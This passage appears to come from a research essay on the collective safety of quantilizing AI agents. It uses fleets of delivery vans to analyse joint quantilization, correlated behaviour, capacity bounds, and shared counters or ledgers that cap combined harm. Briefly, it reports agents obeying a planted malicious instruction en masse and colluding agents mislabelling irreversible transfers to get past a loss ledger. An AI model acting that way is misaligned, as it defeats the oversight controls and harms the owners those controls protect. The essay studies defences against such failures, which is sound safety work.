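The coordinator could also generate exactly ten lists and use the best. Language model developers choose among answers the same way and call the method best-of-n. A list can be used only if it is one of the ten, so its probability of being used is at most ten times its probability under the base, and the guarantee is unchanged. In the normal example, this gains 15.4 instead of 17.55, but the coordinator needs no cutoff.

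Small values of q are much harder. To recover the full 175.5 that separate quantilizers gain, the joint quantilizer would need a q of about 10⁻⁶⁸. It would have to find lists that human crowds almost never produce, so simple trial and error would take about 10⁶⁸ attempts. The guaranteed factor would also be 10⁶⁸, which is too large to give any protection in practice.

The vans don't necessarily need a central server. If they all start from the same random seed, each can generate the same ten lists, find the same winner and carry out its own part. A shared draw was dangerous when it sent every van to the same street, but here it selects a whole pattern of traffic. The vans must also score the lists identically, so each must know the utilities of all the others. If each van instead chose the list with the best entry for itself, the vans would again be choosing separately, and the factor could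 be as high as 10¹⁰⁰.

The list also has to cover the whole period over which harm can build up. If a fleet makes a new joint draw every day, the factor is 10 for each day's harm, but up to 10³⁰ for harm that depends on the pattern of a whole month.

### When there are several fleets

Suppose two developers each run a fleet of 50 vans, and each fleet jointly quantilizes with q = 0.1. Harm that one fleet causes by itself can grow tenfold, but harm that needs both fleets can grow a hundredfold because the two factors multiply, as in Taylor's two games.

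A vehicle the coordinator forgets to count has the same effect as another fleet. If m separate quantilizers operate outside a jointly quantilized fleet, harm that needs the fleet and all m of them can grow by a factor of 1/qᵐ⁺¹.

The developers could restore an overall factor of ten by dividing the allowance. In the normal example, a hundred vans would then gain:

| Coordinators | Vans under each | q for each | Total gain |
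|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 17.55 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.316 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.794 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.977 | 5.5 |

Having a few coordinators is therefore not much worse than having one. It is harder to make the developers keep to their shares. A developer with 50 vans gains 8.0 if it keeps to its share (q = 0.316) and 12.4 if it takes the full allowance (q = 0.1), so each has a reason to take the full allowance. Neither would see a problem in its own records, because its fleet would still be within a factor of ten. Somebody would also have to know how many fleets exist and reduce everyone's share when a new one arrives.

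### Which human crowd should the base describe?

Joint quantilization limits harm only relative to N humans, so Carey's condition now requires the expected joint harm from all N humans to be small. It is small for a hundred drivers on the residential street. But suppose the firm runs 1,000 vans. A thousand independent human drivers would put ten or more on the shortcut on about 54% of days. The guarantee limits the probability of a jam only to ten times that figure, which is more than 1, so it allows a jam every day.

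The firm also has to decide how to model the effects that humans in the base distribution have on each other. Real drivers follow signals, take turns and get out of each other's way. The simplest model leaves this out and treats drivers as independent, so the firm needs to know only each driver's own habits.

Suppose two vans meet at a narrow junction. Each driver goes first half of the time and waits the other half, and because they take turns, they never both go. A model that treats the drivers as independent, with the same individual probabilities, predicts that both go a quarter of the time. If stated utility counts the vans that get through, a joint quantilizer with q = 0.1 that uses this model sends both vans every time, and they collide. The theorem still holds, because it allows a collision to be up to ten times as likely as the model predicts, and a certain collision is only four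 times as likely. If the base distribution instead matched how the drivers actually take turns, the quantilizer would never send both vans, however small q was.

The firm's records show no collisions, so it would wrongly plan for none. Those records describe the real pair, while the quantilizer's harm is limited relative to an imaginary pair. In general, if a model gives each list at most B times its probability under the real crowd, harm is at most B/q times the real crowd's, as derived here. At the junction B is infinite, so the bound sets no limit there.

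Modelling the drivers as independent can also be safer than modelling the real crowd. Suppose a closure on the main road sends all hundred human drivers down the shortcut one day in a hundred, and nobody uses it otherwise. Each driver still uses it with probability 0.01. If the base distribution includes these joint detours, the list with every van on the shortcut saves the most time, so a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it one day in ten. With an independent base distribution, the probability that the quantilizer sends ten or more vans down the shortcut is at most 0.00000076. But the firm would have evidence about the real crowd's harm, because the street would have been full three or four times a year, while nobody has observed the harm of a hundred independent drivers.

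Dependence between humans also changes how much utility is given up for the guarantee. If the utilities of each pair of drivers have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their total rises from 10 to 33, and joint quantilization gains about 58 instead of 17.55 because there are more unusually good days to choose from. There may also be more days that are unusually bad for everyone else, which would raise the human harm that the guarantee multiplies.

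### Can a model learn how people behave together?

Self-driving car researchers need joint models of people for a similar reason. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) point out in *MotionLM* that predicting each road user separately produces inconsistent scenes. Their model, built at the self-driving company Waymo, predicts movements in half-second steps. At each step it chooses each road user's next movement independently, given what all of them have done so far, so their movements depend on one another because each reacts to what the others did earlier. In one predicted scene, a turning vehicle either waits for a cyclist or turns before the cyclist arrives.

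This avoids listing every combination, and a joint quantilizer could use such a model to generate its lists. But the benchmark on which Seff and colleagues reported the best results covers only pairs of road users for eight seconds. A fleet would need the same accuracy for a hundred vans over a whole morning, including the rare crowds that matter most for harm.

Testing models one driver at a time could also lead the firm to choose the wrong model. In *Scene Transformer* (2021), a joint model predicted fewer overlaps between road users than a model that predicted each road user separately, but it did worse when each road user was scored alone.

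Language models are not yet a good substitute for the humans they simulate. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why matching each person's behaviour isn't enough. Two players choose 0 or 1 in each of two rounds and succeed if their choices match in the second. The first player makes the same choice in both rounds. A human second player who sees that choice copies it, while a model does the opposite. Each player chooses 1 half the time in both cases, but the human pair always succeeds and the model pair always fails.

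Zheng and colleagues also tested language models on 30 classic social experiments. The best model had a net score of 0.847 when asked to predict the direction of an effect, but the best score was only 0.453 when models played the participants and the team measured what the group did. Simulated people may also vary too little. Using survey data from Turkey, *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found that independently simulated people clustered on the model's default answer. A joint quantilizer built on such a base could therefore start with many agents acting alike where real people would not.

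The firm could use its records directly instead of a model. A year of records contains 36,500 separate choices but only 365 joint ones, one for each day. If the firm picks one of the best 36 days at random and has the vans repeat that day's choices, expected harm is at most about ten times the recorded daily average, as long as the same choices would do the same harm again. Repeating the whole day's choices also preserves whatever kept the drivers out of each other's way.

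But tomorrow's parcels will be different, and a van that repeats last year's turns can't wait for a pedestrian who wasn't there last year. To keep the drivers' restraint, the list would have to include how they react as well as the routes they took, and one day of driving shows only how they reacted to that day's events.

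## Which extra conditions bring back a usable bound?

Joint quantilization limits every kind of harm, but it needs a coordinator and a model of how people behave together. If the agents choose separately, a guarantee requires a condition on the harm or some outside control. We already know that if each extra actor adds no more harm than the one before, the original factor of 1/q holds for any number of independent agents. Harm from congestion or thresholds doesn't meet that condition, so bounding it requires a different condition or a control. We derive the following bounds because nobody seems to have published them for quantilizers.

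### Room for ten times the usual traffic

The cap on a quantilizer's probabilities also caps the average load. If N agents each take action a with probability at most γ(a)/q, then

expected load ≤ N·γ(a)/q = (expected human load)/q.

For a hundred 0.1-quantilizers on the shortcut, that limit is ten vans. If the street jams only at 30, a jam requires three times the average load, which independent agents hardly ever produce.

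A Chernoff bound puts a number on this. Pick a number w greater than 1 and give each day a score of wˣ, where x is the number of vans on the shortcut. Each van multiplies the score by w with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it alone, so for independent vans the average score is (0.9 + 0.1w)¹⁰⁰. Any day with 30 or more vans scores at least w³⁰. If such days were too common, they alone would push the average too high, so

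P(30 or more vans) ≤ (0.9 + 0.1w)¹⁰⁰ / w³⁰.

The right side is smallest when w is about 3.86, where it equals 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about 2 in 10 million.

The firm doesn't need to know which street its agents will favour. If a thousand streets each carry one human van on average and jam only at 30, the chance that any of them jams is at most a thousand times the chance for a single street, or about 0.0002 a day.

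This guarantee limits the probability of harm, but not how many times higher it is than the human level. The quantilizers are about 10²⁷ times as likely as human drivers to put 30 vans on the street, but the firm can ignore that factor because the resulting probability is so small.

Spare capacity is much harder to find for common actions. The ring road carries ten human vans on average, so the cap would allow an average of a hundred quantilizers there, and the firm would need a road with room for its whole fleet.

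Enough capacity for the average load is not enough to prevent overloads. In the benchmark that Mori and Johnson use, each agent acts with a probability that makes the expected load equal to the capacity. With three agents and capacity for one, the system is still overloaded in 25.9% of rounds. A lower probability would reduce the overloads but leave more capacity unused.

Designers face the same choice when they set q. If the shortcut jams at ten vans, 0.1-quantilizers jam it on 55% of days. Raising q to 1/3 cuts the average number of vans on the shortcut to three, and a jam then occurs about once in three years, but the average time saved falls from 8.1 minutes to 6.2.

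A usable bound still requires knowing roughly where the threshold is. An engineer can look up how many jobs a server can handle, but the funds of August 2007 had no figure for how much selling the market could absorb.

Correlation removes the protection that independence gives. Suppose that on one day in three, a random 30 of the hundred vans take the shortcut together, and on other days none do. Each van still uses it with probability 0.1, but the street jams on a third of days. Jams can't be more frequent than that, because the average load would then exceed ten vans. Even if every pair of vans has a correlation of only 0.1, the average and variance of the load guarantee only that the chance of 30 or more vans is at most about 0.2, which is nearly a million times the limit for independent vans.

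Real agents can be far more alike than that. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) analysed public records of tests in which agents with different tasks came across the same planted malicious instruction. On average, one instruction led 84% of the agents to take the same outside action. At that rate, 84 out of 100 vans would take the same street, which has room for only 30.

### Costs that hardly depend on the crowd

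A bound also returns if a change in the crowd has little effect on the cost of an action. Suppose that moving from any crowd to any other changes this cost by at most L times the total variation distance between them, which is the smallest share of agents that would have to switch actions to turn one crowd into the other.

Quantilizers can't be arbitrarily far from humans. Since γ = qQ + (1 − q)R, a share q of human behaviour already matches the quantilizer's, so the distance is at most 1 − q. Let b be the expected cost to a human among humans. Then

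E_Q[c(a, Q)] ≤ (1/q)·E_γ[c(a, Q)] ≤ (b + L(1 − q))/q.

The first step is the per-action bound within a crowd of quantilizers, and the second exchanges that crowd for a human one. Changing the crowd first gives a better result:

E_Q[c(a, Q)] ≤ E_Q[c(a, γ)] + L(1 − q) ≤ b/q + L(1 − q).

We can test both on a very large fleet in which the cost of using the shortcut equals the share of vans on it. The cost then lies between 0 and 1, L is 1, and b is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

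| q | First bound | Better bound | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.0004 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.00012 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.00010 |

A limit of 9 is useless when the cost can never exceed 1, and a limit of 0.90 is hardly better. Both limits become informative only when q is close to 1, where the agent almost entirely imitates human drivers. A 0.9-quantilizer, for example, saves 5.46 minutes a trip, compared with 5.41 for human drivers.

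The bound is much tighter when L is small compared with b/q. In the original delivery example, each trip down the shortcut cost the residents 5 minutes. Suppose that figure rises by at most 0.1 as the street goes from empty to full. Then b is about 0.05, and the better bound at q = 0.1 is 0.5 + 0.09 = 0.59. The true expected cost is about 0.50.

It also helps if the firm knows that the congestion cost depends only on the shortcut's share. Total variation distance allows for every van that changes its route moving to the shortcut, but the cap lets the shortcut's share grow by only 0.09. The firm can therefore bound the cost of a trip by 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1. The expected cost is then at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which matches the true value in the table.

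This condition doesn't help when harm has a threshold. If the tenth van in a fleet of 100 jams the street, adding that 1% of the fleet raises the cost from 0 to 1, so L must be at least 100.

However, correlation weakens the bound only slightly here. If all the agents share one draw, the crowd on a given day may look nothing like a human one, so the distance can reach 1 instead of 1 − q. The better bound then becomes b/q + L, which raises the limit in the residents' example only from 0.59 to 0.60.

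### A cap on how many agents may act

If the firm can't rely on either fact, it can limit the numbers directly. Suppose the busiest day in its records had five vans on the shortcut and no harm. The firm sets a cap of five and turns away any further vans. If the harm depends only on the number of vans, and extra vans never reduce it, then

H(X) ≤ H(5) = 0 for every load X up to 5.

This holds whether or not the vans choose independently, because the firm counts them instead of predicting how many will come.

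Capping one route barely reduces the average time saved, from 8.1 minutes to 8.05. On an average day, ten vans would take the shortcut without the cap, and about five of them have to take the back roads instead. But the back roads now carry about 45 vans, compared with 4 under human drivers, so they need a cap too. If the busiest harmless days had 11 vans on the back roads and 20 on the ring road, capping both routes at those numbers leaves 64 vans on the usual route and lowers the average time saved to 6.09 minutes.

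Even then, the fleet can go beyond human experience, since human drivers may never have reached all three of those loads on the same day and the capped fleet would do so almost every day. The total can also build up. With five vans a day instead of an average of one, the daily congestion cost is about 25, more than 12 times the human figure of 1.99.

There may also be little evidence that a load is harmless, since human drivers put five or more vans on the shortcut only about once a year. If n days at or above a given load pass without harm, the chance of harm at that load is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by a standard rule. After one year, about 96 such days would support a cap of two vans, giving an upper bound of about 3% on that chance. Equally good evidence for a cap of five would take nearly 80 years to collect.

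### Counters, quotas and staggering

The firm can enforce its cap with a shared counter that approves requests one at a time, like the shared budget ledger. Software for running many agents already includes similar controls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "token bucket", a store of permits that refills at a fixed rate, to limit the combined usage of all agents on one account. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a scheduler that counts requests from the past minute and delays new ones when the count reaches a limit.

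These controls protect the computer service and don't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists existing limits, including Anthropic's, which apply to requests and tokens (small pieces of text) per minute for each organisation and class of model, so a request to write a birthday greeting may count the same as one to sell a thousand shares.

Quotas don't need a live counter. The firm could give five vans a permit each morning and rotate the permits through the fleet. But each van with a permit would take the shortcut that day with probability only 0.1, so the fleet would use one permit every two days on average. A shared counter would allow about five trips a day.

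Random staggering spreads the vans over time without turning any away. Suppose a road closure sends all hundred vans to the shortcut on one morning, and each picks one of a hundred two-minute slots at random. The load in each slot then has the same distribution as a whole day's load from human drivers. If ten vans in one slot would jam the street, the chance that at least one slot jams is less than 1 in 100,000. With only 20 slots, that chance is more than 40%.

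Staggering works only if the harm clears between slots and each van makes its own random draw. Mori and Johnson suggest keeping the draws separate by having a language model set the probability of acting, then using an ordinary random draw for the final choice.

### A test of a shared limit

Mohammadi simulated a more elaborate counter, which adds up expected losses instead of actions. In the simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their owner would tolerate $250,000 a day in unrecoverable losses. A price alert then made all the agents more likely to buy at the same time.

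Every order passed the limits on each agent, yet the total exceeded the owner's limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times that limit on average. With 1,000 agents and the same owner's limit, the total reached 48 times the limit. A shared ledger estimated in advance how much of each order the owner could lose after cancellations and refunds, and refused any order that would take the total over the limit. This kept actual losses near half the limit at every fleet size.

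The ledger had to act before the orders went through. In a simulated day of 1,000 time steps, Mohammadi instead used a switch that stopped the fleet once losses reached the limit. Total losses came to 1.03 times the limit when the switch received loss data instantly, and 2.2 times when the data arrived 50 steps late.

The ledger's protection meant refusing some orders that may have been good. It allowed all routine orders before the alert but only 14% of those during the rush, and routine orders afterwards had to wait until the budget renewed.

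The ledger also failed when the alert made orders harder to reverse. When the owner could recover only 25% of an order's value instead of 75%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, while the ledger still showed a safe total. So a shared limit can work when agents all act at once, but not when the harm from each action rises unnoticed.

### Proposals to limit fleets of agents

Some recent proposals would limit the number of agents by law. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues for a ban on large swarms because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. A ban might improve supervision, but it wouldn't limit the total load, since ten firms with ten vans each could still crowd the same street. It would also rule out useful projects like OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents to solve a mathematical problem, which Davenport himself calls impressive.

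Other proposals limit what each agent can do. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests legal ceilings, like emission standards, on how much agency developers may build into a system. The delivery vans need little agency to jam a street, so such a ceiling would not help here.

The Common Dreams opinion piece *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* proposes tying safeguards, including rate limits and human approval, to powers such as spending money or running code. It argues that regulators can observe these powers more easily than they can measure intelligence. With a list of such powers, a shared counter could also track their use across all agents, but rate limits on each agent would not cap the total.

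Nagaraj and Lee want to limit dependence on any single model before problems occur, because monitoring can't remove a fault that the whole fleet shares. Even if the fleet used several models that chose independently, the vans could behave like the earlier groups that each shared a draw. In that case, all hundred would almost never take the shortcut together, but smaller crowds would still be common.

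### Which actions count as alike?

Every counter needs a rule for what to count, and a rule that is too narrow misses crowds. If the shortcut has two entrances, each with its own cap of five vans, ten vans can still fill the street. In a market, a counter that tracks only share sales would miss sales of futures contracts on those shares, which can also push prices down.

Broader categories aren't necessarily safer. Human drivers make a hundred trips a day without harm, so the firm would cap "trips" at a hundred, and all hundred vans could take the shortcut. A joint cap for the shortcut and the back roads has the same flaw. If human drivers once had a total of 12 vans on the two routes without harm, the cap would be 12, and all 12 could take the shortcut.

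The firm could keep a separate counter for every possible group of actions, but the number of groups grows quickly. Four routes form 15 groups, while 20 filling stations form more than a million. Even then, the counters would cover only the actions somebody had listed. If all the vans use one online map service, they might overload it while driving on different roads, and the route counters would not show the problem.

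Such gaps are more likely to matter because the agents rank their options. A van that can't use the shortcut takes its next-best route, which may be a similar street without a counter.

Reed and colleagues argue that the detailed requirements of the European Union's AI Act may not fit the real risks of some uses, and that they do not cover risks nobody anticipated in 2024. A list of actions to count could go out of date in the same way.

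Mohammadi's design includes a partial remedy. A trusted registry identifies each action from the tool and the form of the request, so an agent can't choose its own label. If the registry can't identify an action, it charges the highest rate among the categories that might apply. The labels matter because losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs when colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable.

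But people still have to choose the registry's categories. Mohammadi's analysis of agent records sorted outside actions by six verbs: pay, refund, delete, update, send and create. Under that scheme, a birthday greeting and a leaked medical file both count as "send". Whoever sets a cap has to predict which actions do harm together, while a quantilizer's designers don't need to know in advance which actions are harmful.

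| Condition | What someone must know | Does it survive correlation? |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | The average human load, the number of agents, and that harm starts well above 1/q times that load | No. The chance of 30 vans can rise from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 3 |
| A cost that changes little with the crowd | The average cost among humans, and a limit L on how much the crowd can change it | Yes. The added term rises only from L(1 − q) to L |
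| An enforced limit on numbers | The highest load known to be harmless, and which actions to count together | Yes, unless the harm of each action also rises |
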